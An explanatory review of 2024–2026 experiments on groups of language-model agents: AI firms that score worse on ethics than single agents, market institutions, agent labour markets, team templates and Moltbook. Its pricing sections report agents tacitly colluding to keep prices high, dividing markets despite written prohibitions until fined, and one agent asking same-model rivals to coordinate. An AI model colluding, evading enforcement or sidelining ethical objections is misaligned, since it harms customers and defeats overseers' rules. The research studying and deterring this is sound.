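*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a firm of agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, a consultancy advised a client on a problem taken from a real US enforcement case. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted to increase its profits, which a lender in the original case had done through discriminatory loans. In the other two tasks, a software team built either a news recommender that could gain views by spreading misinformation or a hospital system that could save money by leaving cases of sepsis untreated.

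They scored each result from 0 to 1 for business success and for ethics, by which they mostly meant consistency with the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. The table shows the firm's score minus the single agent's:

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
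| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, firms got better business results than single agents but behaved less ethically in every kind of task. Single agents refused more consultancy requests, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but this explained only about 22 percent of the gap in ethics. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also judged those from firms to be less ethical. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two kinds of task and stayed the same in the third. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both as a single agent and in firms, and GPT-5-mini's firms struggled with basics such as formatting emails.

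The name and roles of the consultancy probably do not explain the gap. Shen and colleagues gave the single agent a list of the same roles and asked it to simulate the firm's internal discussions before writing its proposal. It had much the same description of the institution, but it also had to consider the whole problem. In the multi-agent firms, an agent that only prepared financial projections or searched the web tended not to consider ethics. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but colleagues ignored their emails and then left those agents out. On the software team, one agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm.

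A firm's structure made little difference. Across 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with different hierarchies and contact lists, hierarchical firms did only slightly worse than others on both business and ethics. Telling some agents to ignore ethics had a clearer effect. Firms with fewer of these agents wrote more ethical but less profitable proposals.

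## Rules of interaction: the same agents under different institutions

Shen and colleagues' firms differed from their single agents mainly in who did which job and who read which email. Those are rules of interaction, and rules can change a result in two ways. Suppose ten villagers vote on digging a well, and seven vote yes. The village gets its well if a majority is enough, but not if the vote must be unanimous. This is a *mechanical effect*, because the same votes lead to a different outcome. A *behavioural effect* occurs when the rule leads people to choose differently. For instance, one of the three villagers who voted no might vote yes under unanimity, to avoid being the person who stopped the well.

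Experimental economists have long separated these effects in human markets. *Antitrust* (Wellford, 1993), a survey written at the US Federal Trade Commission, divides a laboratory market into an environment (what the goods are worth to each trader), an institution (the rules for making and accepting offers) and the behaviour that results from both.

An institution's rules can determine much of the outcome regardless of how the agents reason. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. As long as the programs could not buy above their value or sell below their cost, their markets captured close to 100 percent of the possible gains from trade. If a market of language-model agents performs well, its rules may therefore account for much of that success.

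### A market worth 120

The clearest experiment on rules and language models is in *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026). Four buyers value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers can supply it at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each trader can trade once per period.

When the first buyer trades with the first seller, their joint gain, called the surplus, is 100 − 30 = 70 at any price. At a price of 60, the buyer gains 40 and the seller 30, and a higher price only moves some of the buyer's gain to the seller. The second pair adds 90 − 45 = 45 and the third adds 70 − 65 = 5, for a total of 120. A fourth trade would lose 35, since the last buyer values the good at 50 and the last seller needs 85. The largest possible surplus is therefore 120, from three trades. At any price from 65 to 70, these three buyers want to buy and these three sellers want to sell, which economists call the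 competitive equilibrium.

Chupilkin kept these values and costs fixed and changed how the agents traded. Each agent saw the rules, its own value or cost and the results of earlier periods, but neither the best allocation nor the equilibrium price. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each played ten markets of five periods under every set of rules. Efficiency is the percentage of the 120 that the traders obtained:

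| Market form | How a trade happens | Efficiency (%) | Trades per period | Buyers' share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | Everyone submits a sealed bid or ask, and the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6 | 2.55 | Under half |
| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive once each in random order and accept a standing offer, post their own or pass | 71.5 | 2.42 | Under half |
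| Posted-offer market | Sellers post prices, and all buyers choose one at the same moment | 66.5 | 1.52 | 83.7% |
| Posted-bid market | Buyers post prices, and all sellers choose one at the same moment | 66.2 | 1.41 | 14.3% |
| Bilateral bargaining | The program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and a pair trades if its one bid is at least as high as its one ask | 56.4 | 1.91 | About half |

### What the rules do by themselves

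These differences show that outcomes depend on the institution. Chupilkin takes them as evidence that language models themselves are sensitive to institutions, but some of the differences would have appeared even if the agents had made the same offers under every institution.

If all the agents offer exactly what the good is worth to them, the call market obtains the full surplus of 120. Random pairing obtains 101.25, or 84 percent, averaged over all possible pairings, because the buyer at 100 may meet the seller at 85, and the buyer at 50 may meet the seller at 30. Bilateral bargaining therefore loses about 16 percent of the surplus, on average, from the pairing alone.

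Suppose that every agent is cautious, so each buyer bids 20 below its value and each seller asks 20 above its cost. In the call market the bids are 80, 70, 50 and 30 and the asks are 50, 65, 85 and 105. The two most valuable trades still happen, for a surplus of 115, or 96 percent. Under random pairing, a pair trades only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 40, and the average surplus falls to 67.5, or 56 percent. The offers are the same in both markets, so the matching rule determines how much surplus the agents lose by being cautious. The 40-point difference in efficiency is larger than the 32-point difference in Chupilkin's results.

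The agents did not follow this simple pattern, which would have produced only 1.25 trades per period in bilateral bargaining, but they made 1.91. Their offers are better evidence than the outcomes that the rules affected what they chose to do. Chupilkin reports that buyers bid further below their values, and sellers asked further above their costs, in the continuous double auction than in the call market.

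In the markets where one side posted prices, the other side took most of the surplus, though one might expect the price setters to benefit. Chupilkin suggests that agents posted attractive prices to get a trade, and concludes that they were not simply following a fixed markup.

However, a fixed markup could produce nearly the same split. Suppose sellers always ask 5 more than their cost and every buyer picks the cheapest offer, which is 35. Only one buyer can have it, and if that buyer is chosen at random, buyers receive 87 percent of the surplus on average. If buyers instead post bids 5 below their values and every seller picks the highest bid, buyers receive 16 percent on average. The actual figures were 83.7 and 14.3 percent. The real agents spread their choices somewhat, making about 1.5 trades per period rather than one. But because trades happen mostly at the best price on the list,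 the split can reverse without any change in how generously agents set their prices.

If agents crowded around the same offer, that would also explain why the posted markets had so few trades. A rule that let buyers who missed out try the next seller might remove much of the loss.

The program also lowered bids that were above the buyer's value to that value, and raised asks that were below cost. The prompt told agents not to make such offers, but because the program corrected them, an agent that ignored the instruction and bid 500 would have looked the same as one that bid its full value.

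### Models that suit different markets

The average for each market hides large differences between models:

| Efficiency (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 100.0 | 63.8 | 98.2 | 92.3 |
| Continuous double auction | 35.2 | 81.4 | 89.1 | 80.4 |
| Posted-offer market | 68.2 | 54.8 | 74.8 | 68.2 |
| Posted-bid market | 59.8 | 51.1 | 85.8 | 68.0 |
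| Bilateral bargaining | 81.0 | 33.2 | 57.1 | 54.4 |

Gemini's perfect score in the call market means that all three profitable trades took place in every period. The third trade is worth only 5, so the buyer at 70 and the seller at 65 can have shaded their offers by no more than 5 in total. In bilateral bargaining, Gemini captured close to the 84 percent of the surplus that fully honest offers would capture on average. It captured barely a third in the continuous double auction, where each agent chooses between accepting an available offer and posting one that it cannot revise. Chupilkin does not establish why Gemini did so badly there.

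Claude did better in the continuous double auction than in the call market, while Gemini did better in the call market. Since the matching rules were the same for both models, these differences must come from their choices. The models' ranking would therefore depend on which market was used to test them, with Gemini first in the call market and Claude first in the double auction. Both models are more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

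The prompt gave the name of the market form as well as its rules, so the name itself could have affected the agents' behaviour, a confound that connects this experiment to those on social labels. A phrase such as "continuous double auction" appears in many economics textbooks and could cue a model to act as traders in one are supposed to. Chupilkin could test this by giving each set of rules a neutral name or the name of another market.

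### Do the agents trade like people?

Chupilkin's design comes from human experiments, so the agents' results can be compared with the human ones. In the continuous double auctions that Vernon Smith ran from the 1950s onwards, traders knew only their own values or costs and still reached the competitive price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), which tests language-model agents in the same kind of auction, points out that standard theory assumes an equilibrium without explaining how such traders would reach it. Wellford describes one auction with four buyers and four sellers, as in Chupilkin's markets, in which prices settled at the competitive level by the fourth round.

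Human double auctions are also more efficient than human posted-offer markets. The agents' average efficiencies are in the same order but only five points apart, and for Gemini the order is reversed. Humans and agents differ more clearly on price. According to Wellford, prices in human posted-offer markets tend to start above the competitive level and fall slowly towards it, whereas the agents' posted-offer prices were far below it.

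In bilateral trade, students and AI agents also erred in opposite directions. The economist Edward Chamberlin published a classroom experiment in 1948 in which students walked around the room and bargained with one another. According to EconPort's *Double Auction Market*, they made too many trades, at widely varying prices. In Chupilkin's market, the best number of trades is three per period, and random pairing with honest offers would also produce too many, 3.25 on average. His agents made only 1.91, at prices fairly close to the competitive level.

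Some of this may be due to different rules rather than differences between people and language models, because markets with the same name worked differently in the human and agent experiments. Human traders in a double auction can usually make and accept offers throughout a period, while Chupilkin's agents had one turn each. In the human posted-offer market, buyers shop one after another and go to the next seller when the cheapest is sold out. Chamberlin's students could walk away and try someone else. A fair comparison would put people and agents through the same program.

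If agents showed a human habit that the rules and payoffs gave them no reason to adopt, that would be good evidence of imitation. For example, agents might start with high prices in a posted-offer market because human sellers do, even after the experimenter tells them every buyer's value. The evidence would be stronger if agents behaved as the institution's name suggests when the name conflicted with the rules. Matching the efficiency of human markets is much weaker evidence, since Gode and Sunder's random programs were very efficient without imitating anyone.

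Where researchers have compared people and agents under more similar conditions, they have mostly found differences. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) ran asset markets, each made up of 20 copies of one of six models, and found that they did not replicate the behaviour of traders in 19 human markets run under nearly identical conditions. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied procedures that match participants according to their stated preferences. Economists design some of these procedures so that nobody gains by lying, but people often misunderstand them. The agents behaved more as the designers intended than humans do.

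The same change of rules can have opposite effects on humans and AI agents. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies a market in which the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, as a car mechanic does. In a human experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, letting customers verify which service they had received raised efficiency from 0.13 to 0.34 when sellers competed without reputations. In three sets of simulations with agents, the same change lowered efficiency, in one case from 0.47 to 0.09.

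### Scores, reviews and who pays

Outside the laboratory, trading agents will probably use platforms with ratings and reviews. *House Rules* (2026) tested this kind of platform with a poker tournament that had skill ratings, a marketplace where agents could buy one another's code, and a public chat. Over 39 main runs and some additional controls, it varied the rules while keeping the underlying task the same.

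Under the same cooperative prompt, agents made 12.2 purchases in three hours when buyers could read public reviews and 2.5 without reviews. The marketplace would still have processed every purchase, so the drop came from the agents' own decisions. Buying less is sensible when agents have less information about what the code is worth.

Payment rules also mattered. In the standard version, the buyer paid the seller for code. When the seller still received credit but the buyer paid nothing, purchases rose from 12.2 to 32.0. This effect is also behavioural, but it differs in kind from those in Chupilkin's markets because the new rule changed the payoffs, and almost anyone would take more code if it were free.

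Scoring agents by their placement in the poker tournament led to an extreme pattern of results, which the researchers call laddering, in 19 of 291 agent-runs. Shuffling the results within each game would produce fewer than one such run. Showing which model each agent ran on prompted one agent to ask others running on the same model to coordinate, but none answered.

### A labour market for agents

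In *When Agent Markets Arrive*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a larger economy called Diagon. It has 25 agents from five model families, each starting with a dollar and a speciality such as coding or data science. In every round, each agent receives two tasks and has to hire other agents to do them. It posts the tasks, the others submit sealed bids with a price and a proposal, and it picks a winner or rejects them all. The winner chooses another AI process to do the work and sets a budget for the job. The employer then inspects the result and chooses to pay between 50 and 100 percent of the agreed price. The payment appears in both agents' records. Every six rounds, the poorest agent leaves and the richest produces a successor, which inherits its skills but not its reputation.

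After 24 rounds, these agents had 3.2 times as much wealth as agents that had to do all their own tasks. But about 42 percent of transactions ended in a dispute, and the rate did not fall. Employers could tell excellent work from obvious failures but were bad at judging anything in between.

Some of the gain in wealth may come from the payment rules rather than from exchange. Average quality improved much less than wealth did, at 0.55 with the market and 0.46 without it. Specialists may also have done the work more cheaply, but the two economies paid agents differently. Self-sufficient agents were paid according to an objective score, whereas contractors in the market received at least half the price even for poor work. The reward for an unfilled task also rose by 15 percent each time nobody took it. Testing self-sufficient agents under the market's payment rules would show how much exchange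 itself contributed.

Liu and colleagues then varied one feature at a time. When agents could see one another's model family, the share of trade between families fell from 86 to 67 percent. With five agents per family, choosing partners at random would give 83 percent, so agents seem to have favoured their own family only when they could see it.

Instructing agents to be honest increased disputes and reduced contractors' pay. Liu and colleagues explain that an honest verdict on poor work inevitably causes conflict. This is plausible because much of the work was mediocre, so more disputes are not necessarily a bad sign. Instructions to collaborate lowered the quality of the work, and adversarial instructions made agents trade less outside their own family. Faster selection, in which three agents left every three rounds instead of one every six, worsened every measure.

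The Diagon paper concludes that transparency and honesty norms, which help human markets, can backfire among agents. But no people took part in Diagon, and each of these variations ran only once. The standard market ran three times and was fairly stable, with dispute rates from 40 to 44 percent. Because the 25 agents traded with one another for many rounds, they are closer to one observation than to 25, so the reported significance levels are probably too optimistic. The fall in trade between families is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences need more runs.

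### Seven governments as organisation charts

Rules also determine how agents work together when they share a goal. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, turned seven historical systems of government into ways of organising a team, and compared them with an agent working alone. The agents did not govern anything. They did office tasks such as drafting emails, managing calendars and summarising data. The table shows the average score on the first of two sets of tasks, PinchBench:

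| Template | What it changed | MiniMax M2.5 (%) | Kimi K2.5 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China | A chain of four agents, with an observer who can intervene | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet party-state | A chain of five agents | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | A chain of six agents | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
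| Tang China | A reviewer can return the plan for revision, and six ministries then work in parallel | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| US federal government | Five reviewers in a row, any of whom can end the task | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan | A coordinator divides the work among four independent domains, with an observer | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athenian democracy | Seven citizens vote on a proposal | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

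No template was best for more than one model. The US template is weak partly because work must pass five reviewers. If each approves 90 percent of the work and any rejection is final, only 0.9⁵ = 59 percent gets through. Under the Tang template, rejected work goes back for another attempt, so a reviewer who approves 90 percent at first will usually approve the rest eventually.

That depends on the model being able to satisfy the reviewer. With Kimi, the Tang reviewer rejected the same proposal up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the 32-step limit without approval. The same rule that corrected MiniMax's mistakes kept Kimi in a loop. Gemini averaged fewer than six steps under this template, so its failure must have another cause.

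The prompts varied along with the structure, although Fei and colleagues call the structure the only variable. Each agent received a "soul prompt" with an institutional persona, and the seven Athenians had different political leanings, such as fiscal conservative and civil libertarian. The Soviet and Mongol templates are both chains and differ by just one link, yet Kimi scored 8.7 percent with one and 67.3 percent with the other. An extra link can hardly explain a difference of 59 points. Either the wording of the prompts or chance might explain it, because each combination ran only once. Swapping the personas between two chains, or removing them, would help show how much the personas matter.

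On the second set, ClaweBench, which has 104 longer tasks, the gap between the best and worst arrangements was 8 to 12 points, compared with about 60 on the first set. The Tang template, which gave MiniMax its best result on the first set, did no better on ClaweBench than MiniMax working alone.

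## Price-setting agents: do instructions and prohibitions bind?

A company that lets an agent set its prices usually can't change how its market works, but it can choose the agent's instructions. Pricing experiments keep the market fixed and vary the instructions, so they show how much instructions can change an agent's behaviour when other behaviour would be more profitable.

### How sellers keep prices high without talking

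Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. Most buyers choose the cheaper product, some prefer a particular seller, and some buy nothing if both are expensive. Most of the experiments below share one demand formula, which gives these profits per period:

| Your price | Rival's price | Your profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
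| $1.66 | $1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

The competitive price is $1.47, the Nash equilibrium if the sellers meet only once. A single owner of both companies would charge the monopoly price of $1.92. When both sellers charge $1.92, either can gain 7.2 by cutting its price to $1.66, so they face much the same temptation as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

If the sellers compete every period, the rival can respond to a price cut by charging $1.47 from then on. The seller that cut its price would then gain 7.2 once and lose 11.5 in every later period. Staying at $1.92 is therefore better for any seller that values a dollar of next period's profit at about 40 cents or more today. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high in this way without any agreement.

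The threat works only if the rival notices the price cut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, show that, in general, the threat deters a seller only if the seller values a dollar next period at *G* / (*G* + *ρL*) of a dollar today or more. Here *G* is the one-time gain from undercutting, *L* is the loss in each later period, and *ρ* is the chance that the rival detects the cut. If that chance is one quarter, the required value in the example rises from about 40 cents to about 70.

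The experiments tested these predictions on agents running on a small version of DeepSeek-R1. When both agents were told to value next period's profit at 95 percent of the current period's, the average price was $1.80. When both were told to value only the current period, they charged $1.47. With one agent under each instruction, the price settled at $1.62. When both had the 95 percent instruction but one couldn't see the other's past prices, it settled at $1.58. The instruction about the time horizon had a strong effect, in the direction theory predicts.

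### Two wordings of the same job

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in this market for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written for itself in the previous period. It did not see the demand formula, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

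The researchers compared two prompts, P1 and P2, which both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore. P1 also included an instruction not to take actions "which undermine profitability". P2 allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included a note that pricing below a competitor usually means selling more. It also included an instruction to settle on a strategy only once the agent was confident that no other was more profitable.

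Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level over 21 runs each. P2 agents averaged about $1.69 in the last 50 periods. P1 agents charged substantially more, sometimes more than the monopoly price, and their combined profits were close to the maximum. The hint about undercutting gave P2 agents no new information, because P1 agents, when asked, also knew that a lower price sells more. The two prompts differ in several phrases, so the experiment can't show which phrase mattered.

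The wording may have affected prices through the notes the agents wrote. P1 agents wrote more about keeping prices steady, and P2 agents wrote more about undercutting. To test whether such notes influenced prices, the researchers went back to early periods of finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the agent's next price by about 4 cents on average, and one about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Both replacements erased the agent's original notes, so the opposite effects must come from the content of the new sentences.

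Other instructions made little difference. A version of P2 that told agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit produced an average price of $1.685, almost the same as before. Keppo and colleagues' impatient agents probably reacted much more strongly because their prompt gave future profit no value. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, the answer was no, so a merchant can't rely on such an answer.

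*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. P1 again led to significantly higher prices and profits than P2, but collusion was weaker. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76 percent of P1 runs and the monopoly level in only about 5 percent. Under P2, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. The wording largely determined whether DeepSeek's prices rose above the competitive level, whereas with GPT-4 it affected how far above that level prices rose.

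Newer models still charge high prices in this market. In early 2026, Fish and colleagues ran P1 on GPT-5.2 and found an average price of $1.79. In a pilot with GPT-6-Luna, *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found collusion in three of five markets, while prices in the other two stayed above the monopoly level. An agent that replaced one of the sellers started near the price ceiling mentioned in its prompt. The ceiling was meant only as a limit, but it may have acted as a suggestion.

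Agents can set high prices without colluding successfully. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) compared inexpensive models from four companies. Profits were substantially above the competitive level in all 20 markets with Claude agents, 10 of 20 with DeepSeek and 6 of 20 with GPT. The GPT agents charged more than a monopolist would, but their plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to their rivals' prices. Their customers paid more than they would have under collusion, and the sellers often gained little.

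### Telling agents not to collude

If an innocuous phrase can raise prices, an explicit prohibition might lower them. Three studies tested this and got very different results.

In the study by Keppo and colleagues, a plain instruction to avoid collusion, which did not explain how, led two patient GPT-5-mini agents to price so low that they gave up most of the profit they could have made by competing normally. They charged $2.31 on average without the instruction and $1.04 with it. The higher price is well above the monopoly level and, by the demand formula, would earn each seller about 24, hardly more than competition does. The lower price would earn about 2.

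Garra instead added a warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices. The average price across seven P1 runs fell from $1.73 to $1.58, but prices in six of those runs were still above the competitive level. The price gap between P1 and P2 was no longer statistically significant, but with seven runs per prompt this is weak evidence that the gap had disappeared. It also narrowed partly because P2 prices rose.

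Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used a different kind of market, in which two firms choose how much to produce of two products and prices fall as total output rises. One firm can make the first product for $40 and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. They took this market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where agents sometimes divided it completely, even though they could not communicate. In those cases, each firm made only one product and never returned to the one it had abandoned.

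Firms would specialise somewhat even without collusion. With these costs, a firm in the competitive equilibrium would devote about 64 percent of its output to its cheaper product. The researchers compared the actual division with this benchmark and sorted the results into five tiers, from no evidence of collusion (0) to severe collusion (4). A run counts as severe if, for example, a firm devotes more than about 84 percent of its output to one product.

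One version of the prompt contained a "constitution" that prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. It warned that someone might monitor the firms' decisions and told each firm to compete independently and maximise its own profit. Collusion was severe in 50 percent of runs without the constitution and 44.4 percent with it. The average tier fell only slightly, from 3.10 to 3.02.

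### Why the prohibitions had different effects

The table compares the three studies:

| | Keppo and colleagues | Garra | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Two sellers set prices | Two sellers set prices | Two firms choose quantities of two products |
| Added text | An instruction to avoid collusion | A warning about monitoring and penalties | A list of prohibitions, a warning and a reminder to maximise profit |
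| Language model | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and pairs of these |
| Past periods shown | Up to 100 | Up to 100 | Up to 30 |
| Time horizon | Next period's profit worth 95% of today's | Long-run profit | Long-run profit |
| Runs per condition | 5 | 7 | 90 |
| Result | Price fell from $2.31 to $1.04 | Price fell from $1.73 to $1.58 | Severe collusion fell from 50% to 44.4% of runs |

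The choice of language model alone can't explain the conflict, because the studies with the largest and smallest effects both used GPT-5 Mini. Under the constitution, GPT-5 Mini's average tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60, while Grok's fell from 3.20 to 2.40. The overall average doesn't show these differences between models, although each of these figures comes from only 15 runs.

Memory and time horizon are also unlikely explanations. Agents in all three studies kept notes or plans from one period to the next, and all had reasons to care about future profit. A history of 30 periods is shorter than one of 100 but still long enough for an agent to notice that a rival has stopped making a product. Chance is a poor explanation for Keppo and colleagues' result, even with five runs, because the drop was far larger than the variation between runs.

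The wording is a more plausible explanation. Keppo and colleagues' agents received a simple instruction, while Garra's were told about a regulator but not told to do anything. The constitution prohibited collusion but also repeated the goal of maximising profit, so an agent could easily treat its choices as ordinary profit-seeking.

The market may matter just as much, because it determines what an agent has to do to comply. A seller that sets prices can comply by lowering them. It also has a familiar textbook answer to follow, since prices fall to cost in the standard model of price competition with identical products. In the quantity market, each firm has a good reason to specialise in the product it makes more cheaply, and it can't easily tell when specialisation becomes illegal division of the market. Giving the same AI model the same sentence in both markets would show how much of the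 difference comes from the market.

The studies also measured different outcomes. The constitution might have lowered prices without changing who made which product. Total profits fell by about 4 percent under the constitution, so any effect on prices was probably small.

### How the governance graph works

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested a system that could punish firms. They call it a governance graph because it consists of legal states and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as Active and can move to Warning, then Fined, then Suspended. A fifth state, Credited, lets a fined firm return to good standing.

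Before the first round, the system publishes a file that lists all the states, moves, penalties and conditions. Each round then works as follows:

1. Each firm's prompt shows a notice with its current status, any penalties, how to recover and the status of its rival.
2. The agents choose their quantities.
3. An ordinary program called the Oracle checks the public market data for signs of collusion, such as firms changing output together, one firm dominating a product, or strong specialisation. If a measure crosses a fixed threshold, the Oracle opens a case.
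4. The published rules match the case and the firm's current state to a move, such as from Warning to Fined.
5. A second program, the Controller, checks that the file permits this move and that any waiting period has passed. It then applies the penalty and records the move in a log that nobody can alter.
6. The market sets prices, and the agents see the results and update their notes.

Fines start at 35 percent of the round's profit and rise to 75 and then 100 percent, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't produce anything for a fixed number of rounds. Warnings expire, and a firm that stops dividing the market for two rounds earns a credit it can use to reduce its fine.

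If a firm almost stops making product B, the Oracle detects the specialisation and the firm receives a warning. If the firm continues, it loses 35 percent of its profit and then more. It can begin to recover once it has made enough of B again for two rounds. Apart from suspensions, the system never changes the quantities an agent chooses.

Under the governance graph, severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent of runs and the average tier to 1.82. The average tier fell for all three models and all three mixed pairs. Over 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only 9 runs involved no enforcement. So reading the rules was not enough to make many agents obey them. These agents continued to divide the market until it cost them money, and some continued after that.

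The result is strong, but the measure of success is closely related to what the system punishes. The Oracle checks for specialisation and concentration, firms receive notices to diversify, and the collusion tiers measure the same two things. Total profits fell by 16 percent, but that drop includes the fines, so it doesn't show how much customers benefited.

### Stated norms and enforced rules

The constitution is only a stated norm, even though it mentions monitoring, because nothing in the market depended on whether the agents complied.

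The governance graph combines enforcement with notices, which appear every round and give each firm its own status and exact instructions. These notices are much more specific than the constitution, so some of the improvement may come from better instructions rather than enforcement. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing the notices without collecting fines, or collecting fines without showing the notices.

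Garra tested the second possibility in the price-setting market. A program estimated the chance of detection from average prices over the previous 25 periods and kept a running total of how much each seller had overcharged. Each period, it multiplied the two and subtracted the result from the profit the agent saw. The agents did not know about the penalty, and their plans showed no clear sign that they had worked it out.

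Under P1, this hidden penalty reduced the average price to $1.51, compared with $1.58 for the written warning. Only three of seven runs ended above the competitive level, and in the last 50 periods the penalty took less than 5 percent of profits on average. An enforced rule can therefore influence agents that have never read it. With so few runs, however, the difference between the penalty and the warning is uncertain.

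Designers can also change the market without prohibiting anything. Garra added a third seller that chose random prices near $1.47, and the agents' prices fell below the competitive level for that market. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, however, three agents charged $2.00, the monopoly price for three sellers. With four agents the price fell to $1.63, and with five it never stabilised. The researchers put the five-seller price of $1.51 at 3 percent above the competitive price, but they used the competitive price for two sellers. The formula for the competitive price gives about $1.31 for five sellers, so $1.51 was about 15 percent above it.

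### The case for institutional design

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that the safety of a group of agents depends on the institution around them as well as on the models. Agents that each seem acceptable when tested alone can together keep prices high, even if none of them intends to collude. People can read published rules, check the log and change a penalty that does not work, but they cannot reliably inspect an agent's motives, and a company can replace the model at any time.

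They also give a condition for when punishment should deter collusion:

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*

Here *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected size of the penalty, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. In the earlier example, each seller gains 11.5 per period by colluding. If a penalty follows half the time, it must be at least 23 for an agent that cares only about profit to prefer competing.

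This argument assumes that agents respond to profit more reliably than to instructions. That was broadly true in the quantity market but not everywhere. Keppo and colleagues' GPT-5-mini agents gave up nearly all their profit to follow one sentence, so written prohibitions can bind. The GPT agents in *Who Leads and Who Collects* did not calculate profits, so a fine designed for a profit-maximiser might not change their behaviour.

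The institution also has to recognise the harm, and both enforcement systems relied on complete public data and a known competitive benchmark to do so. A real regulator would have to estimate that benchmark. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to exploit fixed thresholds. For example, their concentration limit for recovery would allow one firm to make about 77 percent of a product, compared with 64 percent under competition. Two firms could divide much of the market and still satisfy that limit. An agent that also follows the purpose of the rule would not exploit that gap, so better institutions don't remove the need for well-behaved models.

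## Moltbook: what agents did on a copy of Reddit

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It copies the design of Reddit, where people post in communities devoted to a topic, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down. Researchers wrote every agent's instructions in the pricing experiments, but thousands of people brought their own agents to Moltbook, with different language models and instructions. The site was what these agents had in common, so their behaviour can help show whether an interface built for people leads agents to use it as people do.

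### How an agent takes part

Agents usually join through OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the owner installs Moltbook's skill file, a set of instructions for using the site. The file tells the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, a list of chores that OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes by default. On each run, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it step by step. A human confirms ownership of the agent by email and with a post on X.

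The owner can also write a persona file, SOUL.md, which sets the agent's values, tone and limits. Suppose the file describes a patient gardener. At ten o'clock OpenClaw wakes the agent, which fetches the checklist, reads the newest posts, comments on one about soil and stops until half past ten. The comment depends on the language model, SOUL.md, Moltbook's files and the posts the agent has just read.

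The site grew very quickly and then slowed down. For *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) collected 2.19 million posts and 11.25 million comments from the site's first 61 days, and half of the comments came in the first nine. On 10 March, Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Meta had agreed to buy the site. The broadcaster DW reported that its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, would join Meta Superintelligence Labs. Moltbook was still running in April, when researchers at Columbia University used it for a controlled experiment on personality files.

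### The same communities on both sites

Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, compared five communities that exist under the same names on Moltbook and Reddit: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and offmychest, where people share personal troubles. They used 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit, all from the two weeks after Moltbook opened.

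| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5,042 | 81,083 |
| Posts and comments per author | 14.8 | 2.3 |
| Share written by the most active 1% (%) | 47.7 | 13.5 |
| Gini coefficient of activity | 0.84 | 0.47 |
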